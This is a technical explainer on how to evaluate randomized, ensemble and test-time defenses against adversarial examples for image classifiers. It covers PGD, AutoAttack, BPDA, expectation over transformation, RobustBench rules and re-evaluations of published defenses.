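# Evaluating randomized, ensemble and test-time adversarial defenses

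## What these defenses do and what an evaluation measures

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture, gives each possible class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. After ordinary training, an attacker can make them predict a wrong class by changing the colour values by tiny, well-chosen amounts that a person would not notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A defense is any change to the classifier, its training or the way it is run that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find.

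The best-studied defense, adversarial training, produces an ordinary fixed network that always gives the same output for the same input. Randomized defenses instead draw random numbers while classifying, ensemble defenses combine several networks, and test-time defenses alter the input or the network before classifying. Any of these techniques can make an attack fail even though adversarial examples still exist, which is why the first published robustness figures for these defenses have so often been far too high.

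### The attacker and the score

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum distance allowed. Most work measures distance by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

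Evaluators also have to specify what the attacker knows. They usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the whole defense, including its weights. If the defense draws random numbers, this attacker knows how it draws them but cannot see the particular numbers in advance. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker, because we learn little about the classifier from a score that depends on keeping the method secret.

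The score itself is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, define it as the fraction of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation the budget allows. The word "every" makes this a worst-case quantity, and a formula for the worst case is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

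Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation, $f$ the classifier and $L$ a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the expression is the share of inputs that $f$ misclassifies under some allowed perturbation, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

The trouble is the max. Finding it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so evaluators run an attack and count the images that survive. Suppose the worst perturbation is $\delta^*$ and the attack comes back with some weaker $\hat\delta$. Then

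$$L\big(f(x+\hat\delta),y\big) \le L\big(f(x+\delta^*),y\big)$$

and an image with a perfectly good adversarial example may go into the count as robust. The error only runs one way. A poor attack can make robust accuracy look too high and can never make it look too low on the images tested, so a measured value is an upper bound. (Proofs of robustness give a lower bound, usually a much looser one.)

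The gap can be large even for plain fixed networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under a common 50-step attack, but 42.43%, about nine points lower, for the same kind of network under a stronger set of attacks.

### How the attacks work

The common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss lists, for every colour value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose a little, and a neural network yields the whole list in one backward pass. PGD uses it to climb. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

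$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta^{t-1}} L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of perturbations inside the budget. The attack starts from a random $\delta^0$ in that set. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction, so every colour value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection then clips any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original. Ten steps of 2/255 are typical when the attack is part of training; Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations to test finished defenses.

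A step size that suits one network can be a bad choice for another. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, removes this source of error and is the core of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for testing fixed models. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones: APGD on the cross-entropy loss, APGD on a loss based on the margin between class scores, a search for the smallest perturbation that works, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On the RobustBench project page, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in which a model scores 58% under plain PGD and 52% after the two APGD attacks. The example uses only 50 test images, so the gap is three images and serves only as an illustration, but scores are usually lower under APGD.

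PGD and APGD need gradients that lead toward adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist, but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. Athalye and colleagues distinguish several causes. An operation such as rounding has no usable derivative, a random operation gives a different gradient on every run, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. They also list symptoms: a one-step attack beats a multi-step attack, an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them, or an attack that may change the image without limit fails to reduce accuracy to 0%. An evaluation that shows any of these symptoms has probably measured a failing attack.

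There are several ways around a masked gradient:

- **BPDA**, backward pass differentiable approximation, runs the real defense forward and a smooth stand-in backward. Take a defense that rounds the colour values with a function $g$ before a classifier $f$ sees them. The derivative of $g$ is zero almost everywhere, but $g(x) \approx x$, so the attacker pretends on the backward pass that $g$ did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong and, over enough steps, good enough. Using the stand-in in both directions works much worse, because the attack then never sees what the defense really outputs.
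- **A transfer attack** builds adversarial examples on one model, often the undefended network underneath, and tries them on another. It needs no gradient from the defended model at all. It works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.
- **A decision-based attack** sees only the predicted label. It proposes changes, watches whether the label flips, and closes in on the boundary between classes. No masking of gradients can stop it, though it learns very little from each query. RayS is an attack of this kind, and in the RobustBench paper Croce and colleagues note that a leaderboard built on it still tended to overestimate robustness.

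All of these are building blocks for an adaptive attack, which someone assembles for one particular defense after studying how that defense works.

### Three families of defense

A simple randomized defense resizes each image to a random size before classifying it. The attacker computes a gradient at one size and takes a step that raises the loss there, but the classifier then draws a different size, at which the pixels blend differently. A gradient from a single draw is therefore a noisy estimate of the direction that raises the average loss over sizes. The standard remedy is to average the gradients from several draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

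Suppose an ensemble of five networks classifies images by majority vote. The vote count changes only when a network's answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can instead target the average of the five networks' scores, whose gradient is the average of their separate gradients. But those gradients partly cancel where they point in different directions, and a network with very large gradients can dominate the average. The average gradient can therefore be small or erratic even when an easy perturbation would fool three of the five networks, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

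*Test-time defenses* run an optimization or some other iterative process while classifying an input. Some update the network on each incoming batch of images before classifying it, using an objective that needs no labels, such as making predictions more confident. The weights used to classify an attacked image therefore don't exist until the image arrives, and a gradient through the old weights is a gradient through the wrong network. In principle, the attacker should take the gradient through the whole update, but this means differentiating through every optimization step, which is slow and prone to vanishing or exploding values. Other test-time defenses leave the weights alone and modify the image, which is called purification. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine test-time defenses and measured a lower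 robust accuracy than the published figure for every one. The paper calls these defenses "adaptive", but the term is unrelated to adaptive attacks.

Real defenses mix these ingredients freely: a purifier may add random noise, and an ensemble may pick its members at random.

These defenses may still improve robustness. A random resize might remove some perturbations, and a perturbation that must fool three networks might be harder to find. But the defenses damage the gradient either way, so the results of an attack that ignores this damage can't show whether robustness has improved.

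### The yardstick and the model underneath

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step it perturbs the training images with PGD and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to classify the perturbed images correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner part of adversarial training is the same worst case that an evaluation tries to measure. That is a good reason to expect the method to work, but it became the standard for comparison mostly because it held up under attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients; their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard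 now lists that group's model at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered its accuracy by only about three points. It also helps that adversarial training produces a fixed network with ordinary gradients, which standard attacks can use.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute per iteration as normal training. It also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. These drawbacks help explain the appeal of defenses that can be added to a network after training.

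In April and May 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%. A 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, achieved this with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A normally trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Defenses probably have less room to improve than their scores suggest. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws level off near 90%, and in a small study they estimated that people also get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. If a defense scores 95% at this budget, the first explanation to consider is that the attack was too weak.

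An add-on defense needs to be compared with its static base model, which is the same network with the defense switched off. Comparing it with the top leaderboard entries is not enough, because its score includes whatever robustness the network already had. Three leaderboard entries illustrate this. Two insert MeanSparse, an operator that makes a network's internal features sparser, into adversarially trained networks. The third adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

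| Defense | AutoAttack | Lowest known figure | Static base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Every add-on improves on its base model under AutoAttack. APGD with BPDA eliminates the gains of the MeanSparse entries, and adversarial examples transferred from the base model eliminate the neural ODE's gain. All three then score below their base models. The deficit in the first row is only 0.61 points, too small to make much of, but the apparent gain of 1.57 points is gone. It is easy to mistake an AutoAttack result for a model's actual robustness, as Bunzel does in naming the first MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

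The base model also determines how to interpret a defense's reported robust accuracy. If the base model already scores 63% without the defense, 60% with it is a loss of three points. The same 60% would be remarkable with a normally trained base model, since all of it would have to come from the defense.

### What the standard benchmark leaves out

RobustBench requires a model to have gradients that are generally nonzero, a fully deterministic forward pass, and no optimization loop during classification. These rules date from the original paper, and the project page still listed them in May 2026, with an exception for defenses that have concrete provable guarantees.

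The restrictions have practical reasons. Randomness adds noise to every gradient estimate and changes what robust accuracy means, since the same input can get different answers. An optimization loop makes the backward pass very difficult or extremely compute-intensive. Croce and colleagues wrote that no standard evaluation of such models had proved reliable across methods, and that they preferred a narrow leaderboard to a misleading one. They promised to lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared.

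Deterministic ensembles can qualify for the leaderboard, and several are on it. The neural ODE entry is borderline, because Croce and colleagues count the same defense as a test-time method in their 2022 re-evaluation. The leaderboard otherwise excludes randomized models and models that optimize during inference, and their figures depend on the attack each evaluator chose to build. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a September preprint, reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomized defense, about three points above the leaderboard's best of 73.71%. That figure comes from the preprint's own run of the AutoAttack version for randomized models, with 20 random draws per gradient. It can't replace the leaderboard's best as the benchmark until someone else has attacked the defense with a method designed for it.

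## Attacking a randomized defense by averaging over its random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over several random draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) developed it to make adversarial physical objects, rather than to test defenses. The angle and lighting change each time a camera sees an object, and ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working after such changes.

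Their remedy was to optimize over the whole range of views at once. Let $T$ be a distribution over transformations $t$, such as random rotations and changes of lighting, and let $y_{\text{adv}}$ be the class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. They search for the altered input $x'$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x'))\big]$$

while a penalty keeps $t(x')$ looking like $t(x)$. For a solid object, $x'$ is the pattern on its surface and $t$ renders the object from a random viewpoint. The group 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to pass for a rifle. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and a turtle in only 2. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso worked less well, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled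 correctly.

Attacking a randomized defense is the same mathematical problem, with the defense's random numbers in place of the camera angle. The defense's designer chooses the distribution, though, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that wider distributions generally require larger perturbations. But the network still has to classify unaltered images correctly under nearly every draw, so the designer can't make the distribution very wide.

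### One gradient from many draws

Write $r$ for the random numbers and $\ell(x', r)$ for the loss at $x'$ when the defense draws $r$. The attacker wants to raise the average loss and needs its gradient. If the distribution of $r$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient and the expectation can change places:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(x',r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(x',r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(x',r_i)$$

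So the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average by sampling $m$ draws and averaging their gradients. PGD with EOT then goes as follows:

1. Start from a random $x'$ inside the perturbation budget.
2. Draw $m$ fresh sets of random numbers and run the defended classifier on $x'$ once with each.
3. Combine the $m$ outputs into one loss and compute its gradient with respect to $x'$.
4. Take the usual PGD step with this gradient.
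5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, then test $x'$ on new draws that the attack has not used.

Each step costs $m$ forward and backward passes, so 100 steps with 20 draws take 2,000 of each per image.

For example, suppose one entry of the gradient has a true mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 from draw to draw. PGD uses only the sign of the entry. Averaging $m$ draws reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so under a normal approximation the average has the correct sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is about 54% with 1 draw, 62% with 10, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400.

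When only 54% of the signs are correct, the wrong moves nearly cancel the right ones. If every entry of the gradient had this mean and this noise, a one-draw step would raise the average loss by only about 8% as much as a step with every sign correct, to first order. With 100 draws the figure is 68%, and with 400 it is 95%. Real defenses can be much more or much less noisy than this. PGD also takes many steps, each with new random numbers, so some of the errors cancel. Evaluators later found that the defenses discussed below can be broken without EOT too.

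### Average loss or averaged prediction

The 2017 objective is an average of log-probabilities. When Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to defenses in 2018, they wrote it with the classifier's average output, $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T} f(t(x))$, instead. The name EOT now covers both, and they can lead an attack to different perturbations. With $p_r$ for the probability that the classifier gives the true class under draw $r$, and cross-entropy as the loss, the two targets are

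$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[-\log p_r(x')\big]}_{\text{average loss}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-\log \mathbb{E}_r\big[p_r(x')\big]}_{\text{loss of the averaged prediction}}$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never the smaller of the two. (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the same inequality to justify training a network on noisy images.) An attack can therefore push the average loss very high and leave the averaged prediction correct. Take a problem with two classes, a defense with two equally likely draws, and two candidate perturbations:

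| Perturbation | True-class probability, draw 1 | True-class probability, draw 2 | Average loss | Averaged probability | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.999 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.50450 | 0.68 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

If the defense averages its probabilities before it decides, Q fools it and P does not. An attack that maximizes the average loss would still choose P, whose average loss is nearly three times as high, because the logarithmic loss grows without bound as the correct class's probability on a single draw approaches zero. An attack that maximizes the loss of the averaged prediction would choose Q.

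The gradients show where the difference comes from. For $m$ draws,

$$\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla(-\log p_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The average loss gives every draw the same weight, $1/m$, while the loss of the averaged prediction gives more weight to draws that the classifier still gets right. At P, the first draw gets 99% of the weight and the second gets 1%.

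This still doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. At a probability of 0.999 the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, is almost flat, so the first draw's own gradient nearly vanishes. Even after the weighting, the gradient of P with respect to the gap between the two class scores is about ten times as large for the draw that is already fooled. (Under the average loss, the gradient is 990 times as large.) *Strength in Numbers* (2018) raises the same concern about ensembles that average their members' probabilities. Its evaluation removes the softmax and attacks each member's margin, the true class's raw score minus the highest other score. An average of margins is also a different target from the averaged probability, so the evaluator has to score the result with the defense's real decision rule, whichever loss guides the search.

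If the defense averages probabilities over many draws, the attack should target the loss of the averaged prediction. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacks this loss directly for classifiers that add noise to the image, and *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) writes out the loss for $m$ draws. The 2019 paper also attacks the averaged probabilities when the defense takes a majority vote over draws, and reports that this finds good adversarial examples against the vote as well.

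When a defense instead answers from a single draw, the attacker wants as many draws as possible to be wrong. The average loss is the usual choice because it treats the draws separately, but it is imperfect. P fools one of two draws and Q fools both, yet P has the higher average loss. A loss that stops growing once a draw is clearly wrong would fit this goal better.

Some defenses use the average loss to choose a label. *Adv-BNN* (2018), a defense with random network weights, predicts the label with the lowest expected loss. The attack in its own evaluation targets the average loss, using one fresh draw of the weights per step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) reports that averaging the gradient over several draws made the attack more stable and more effective. Under that attack, the defense was not significantly more robust than a comparable network without random weights.

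Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) say in *Attacking Bayes* that an attack on a stochastic classifier should target the loss of the expected prediction, and that averaging the gradients of the loss is a weaker attack when the loss is convex. This is good advice for the classifiers they study, which average their predictions, but it doesn't apply to a defense that answers from one draw and never computes the averaged prediction.

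### Random resizing and padding

In the best-known tests of EOT, Athalye and colleagues (2018) attacked three randomized defenses. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had proposed one of them, which resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random side length from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. Xie and colleagues kept the range of sizes small because a larger one would have reduced accuracy on unaltered images too much.

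This gives 12,528 possible patterns. Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking all of them at once was "computationally impossible", so for their strongest test they attacked an ensemble of 21 fixed patterns on 500 images. They used C&W, an iterative attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, among other attacks. On the 21 patterns, it reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a normally trained ImageNet network, to 0.6%. When the defense drew its patterns at random, accuracy was 62.9%, because the perturbations had overfitted to the 21 patterns. The lowest accuracy they reported for this network with random patterns, 32.8%, came from an attack that takes a single gradient step.

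EOT avoids the overfitting by drawing new patterns at every step, without having to go through all 12,528. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at an ε of 0.031, which is 8/256. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Their attack also steered every image to a wrong class chosen at random in advance, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. These figures are for Inception-v3, whereas Xie and colleagues' best version put the same random layers in front of an adversarially trained network, which had some robustness of its own.

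### When the transformation has no gradient

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, argued that a strong defense of this kind should be both random and impossible to differentiate. They tested five transformations:

- *Cropping* averages the predictions for 30 random crops of the image.
- *Bit-depth reduction* rounds the colour values to 3 bits.
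- *JPEG compression* saves the image at a reduced quality.
- *Total variance minimization* keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image consistent with them.
- *Image quilting* rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the ten closest matches for each patch.

The strongest of these defenses kept over 60% accuracy when the perturbation's length was 1% of the image's. But the attacker in these tests did not know about the transformation. Even in the strictest setting, which Guo and colleagues call gray-box, the attacker had only the network and its weights. Guo and colleagues called randomness "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses", since a perturbation has to work for a distribution of transformed images.

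The attacker can handle both properties by combining EOT with BPDA, the method that replaces an unusable derivative on the backward pass. If each transformation $t_i$ returns an image close to its input, the identity function can stand in for it, and the gradient estimate becomes

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=t_i(x')}$$

For each of $m$ random draws, the attacker applies the real transformation, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image, and treats it as the gradient at the original image. The attacker then averages these gradients. Averaging reduces the noise from the random choices but not the error from this approximation, so if the approximation is poor, the average converges to a poor direction however large $m$ becomes.

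Some transformations need only one of the two methods. Athalye and colleagues used EOT alone against cropping, since a crop moves the pixels but is easy to differentiate. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression involve no randomness, so BPDA was enough. Total variance minimization and quilting required both. The strongest defense's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. This result refutes the argument that randomness and a missing derivative make the defense hard to attack when the attacker knows about them, but it doesn't refute the gray-box figures, because the attacker here knew the transformation.

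*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) reports a similar result for networks that label every pixel of an image. Input transformations made these networks much more robust to attacks that ignored the transformations, but only slightly more robust to attacks that accounted for them.

### An attack on the wrong defense

The third defense, stochastic activation pruning, adds randomness inside the network (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*). It samples with replacement from each layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes to the next, picking large ones more often, and sets those it never samples to zero. It then scales up the rest so that each activation keeps its value on average. The final prediction is an average over several of these random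 passes through the network.

Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step of the attack, the only draw count they give for the three defenses. They reported 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

Those numbers were measured on a different defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the 2018 re-implementation classified each input from a single pass instead of averaging over passes. A single pass is less accurate, so the 2018 team had to take twice as many samples per layer as Dhillon and colleagues prescribed to bring clean accuracy back to about 83%. In a layer whose activations are all equal, the prescribed number of samples zeroes about 37% of them, and twice that number zeroes only about 14%. The attacked copy was therefore also less random than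 the real defense. Carlini, who wrote the copy, took sole responsibility for the error, and he and Dhillon note that it was found only because both teams had released their code.

On the correct version, with predictions averaged over 100 passes, the 2018 attack fails. Even after more than 10,000 iterations, it steered fewer than half of the images to the chosen wrong class at an ε of 0.031. The erratum puts this down to gradient masking. A further difficulty is that the chance of keeping an activation depends on its size, and so on the image, which violates the condition for exchanging gradient and expectation. The full gradient is

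$$\nabla_{x}\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,\ell(x,r)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell(x,r)+\sum_r \ell(x,r)\,\nabla_{x}P(r\mid x)$$

and averaging the gradients of the sampled passes estimates only the first sum. How much the missing part matters here is unclear.

Dhillon and Carlini then applied BPDA with the plain, unpruned network as the stand-in, running the defended network forward and computing gradients through the plain one on the backward pass. The plain network is a natural stand-in because pruning preserves each activation's average, and in a purely linear network the average output over draws would equal the plain network's output exactly. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the 2018 verdict on the defense was right, although the attack that led to it does not work. Dhillon and Carlini warn against treating BPDA as a cure-all, because in many cases its incorrect gradients weaken the attack.

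### Signs that the averaging has failed

Dhillon and colleagues tested their own defense with an iterative attack that averaged ten draws per step and could change every colour value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. The defended network kept 76.7% accuracy against this attack, but only 50.8% against adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network. They attributed the difference to the noise and heavy computation involved in attacking the randomized network iteratively. That explanation is probably correct, which would mean that the 76.7% reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defense. The same comparison exposed the failure of the 2018 white-box attack, which reached the chosen class on fewer than 50% of images, while transferred examples reached it on 70%.

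If accuracy is still falling as the attacker adds draws or steps, that is another sign that the evaluation stopped too early. In one-step tests by Dhillon and colleagues, accuracy kept falling as the number of draws increased to 1,000. Using 1,000 draws for 512 images took them about six hours on eight GPUs. Evaluators understandably stop early when an attack takes that long, but as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defense does not become more robust because attacking it takes longer. *Strength in Numbers* reports doubling the number of attack iterations on its ensembles until accuracy stopped falling, and evaluators can do the same with the number of draws.

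However, a flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack on the correct version of activation pruning was still failing after 10,000 iterations, so someone who looked only at the number of steps might have concluded that it had converged. A transfer attack from the undefended network is therefore worth running even when EOT seems to have settled.

One-step attacks that beat iterative ones are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues report such a result, with figures of 32.8% after one step and 62.9% after C&W, but the two attacks aren't directly comparable. The one-step attack used its whole budget, while C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that works on the 21 fixed patterns, and a new pattern can easily undo a perturbation that only just works. Arnab and colleagues also saw one-step attacks apparently outperform iterative ones on undefended networks, at large budgets on the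 Cityscapes street-scene dataset. They suspected a property of the data. An evaluator who sees this result should rerun the iterative attack with the same norm and budget as the one-step attack, more steps, and fresh draws at every step before blaming the defense.

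## Deciding how much averaging is needed and whether the randomness helps

Averaging makes an attack take many times more computation, so an evaluator needs to know whether it helps enough to justify this. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-ran five published EOT attacks with one random draw per step, and all five still succeeded on at least 96% of images.

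The first test used a simple defense that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. With an ε of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per image, the attack fooled the classifier every time, whether it used 10 steps with 5 random draws each or 50 steps with 1 draw each. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, both versions succeeded on 99.0% of images.

Three of the five published attacks target defenses from the previous section: Guo and colleagues' random cropping, Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding, and Dhillon and colleagues' activation pruning. The other two target a network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the k largest activations, and a detector by Roth and colleagues that flags images whose prediction is unusually stable under noise.

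| Defense | EOT attack, steps × draws | Success | One-draw attack, steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k largest activations | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

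Some rows are weaker evidence about random defenses than others. The network that keeps only the k largest activations isn't random. The original attack on it adds noise to the image to smooth a jagged gradient. Gao and colleagues used the 2018 team's code, so the activation-pruning row may describe the faulty copy of that defense. Only the detector row compares attacks that use the same amount of compute. Averaging did slightly better there, although according to the paper's appendix, nobody tuned the one-draw attack's step size further.

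### Why short steps can replace extra draws

An attack that makes one random draw per step uses new random numbers each time. If the steps are short, the image barely changes over 30 of them, and together they amount to one longer step in a roughly averaged direction. Gao and colleagues describe this as an implicit expectation across iterations. The effect depends on the step size, which they had to reduce from 0.1 to 0.001 to break random cropping with one draw per step.

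The earlier example of a noisy gradient entry shows why. With one draw, each step moves the colour value in the right direction by only 8% of the step size on average. A thousand steps of 0.1/255 would move it about 8/255 in the right direction, give or take 3/255, enough to use up the usual budget. With steps of 2/255, the value bounces between the two ends of the budget and averages only about 2/255 in the right direction, however long the attack runs.

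Splitting the same thousand computations into 100 steps of 10 draws each gives almost the same result, provided each step is about three times as large. This fits the appendix results, where one-draw attacks worked best with small steps and EOT needed larger ones.

The two approaches are no longer interchangeable when the noise is skewed. Suppose a gradient entry is −0.1 on 60% of draws and +1 on the other 40%. Its mean is +0.34, but PGD uses only the sign, so one-draw steps move the wrong way on average, and shortening them doesn't help. An average of ten draws has the correct sign 99% of the time.

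Gao and colleagues found that EOT helps once a defense is random enough. They tested ImageNet networks that add Gaussian noise to the image and take a majority vote over many draws. With a noise level σ of 0.25, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, one-draw attacks did well if they ran for long enough. With σ = 0.50, attacks using 100 steps of 10 draws produced the attacker's chosen class on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of 1 draw. This improvement is modest and comes from the harder targeted setting, where precise gradients matter most.

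### What the randomness does to accuracy

A defense that is hard to attack may still not be worth using. Gao and colleagues argue that random input transformations provide robustness by making the classifier respond inconsistently to them, and that this robustness is lost when training removes the inconsistency. In their model, the class $y$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, and the input is a single number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of $x$, and the attacker can shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

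The defense adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the classifier then compares $x+\theta$ with a threshold $k$. Without retraining, $k$ stays at 0, which is wrong because the noise has moved both classes to the right by 1 on average. Retraining moves $k$ to 1. With $\Phi_\sigma(z)=\Phi\big(z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)$, the shares of all points that the classifier gets right are

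$$\text{clean}(k)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi_\sigma(k)+\Phi_\sigma(2-k)\big],\qquad \text{attacked}(k)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi_\sigma(k-\varepsilon)+\Phi_\sigma(2-k-\varepsilon)\big]$$

A majority vote over many draws cancels the noise, so after retraining it gives back the undefended classifier. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the formulas give:

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Ratio of the two |
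|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| Noise, not retrained | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Noise, retrained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Noise, retrained, large majority vote | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

Gao and colleagues measure robust accuracy with the ratio, which counts only points that the classifier got right before the attack, whereas RobustBench counts all test inputs. By the ratio, noise helps, and retraining and voting undo the benefit. But noise also reduces the share of all points that survive the attack, from 0.691 to 0.609. The ratio rises because noise lowers accuracy before the attack by an even larger proportion, and the ratio excludes points that were already misclassified.

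Their theorem gives an exact form of the trade-off under narrow assumptions: the defense only adds $\theta$, retraining only changes $k$, voting comes after retraining and uses many draws, and $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1. Under these assumptions, the ratio strictly falls as retraining and then voting raise invariance, the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree on a point.

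The proof is sound, but with $\varepsilon=1$, accuracy under attack over all points is exactly one half for every value of $k$ and for the undefended classifier. The robustness ratio is therefore one half divided by clean accuracy, so it falls only because clean accuracy rises.

With a larger budget, noise does improve accuracy under attack. At $\varepsilon=2$, the undefended classifier gets 0.159 of all points right, and the noisy one gets 0.289 before retraining and 0.240 after. Both noisy scores are still well below the 0.5 that a coin flip would get under any attack. The result is a useful warning about normally trained networks, which also get almost nothing right under attack, so a defense can raise their score from zero partly by making their answers more random.

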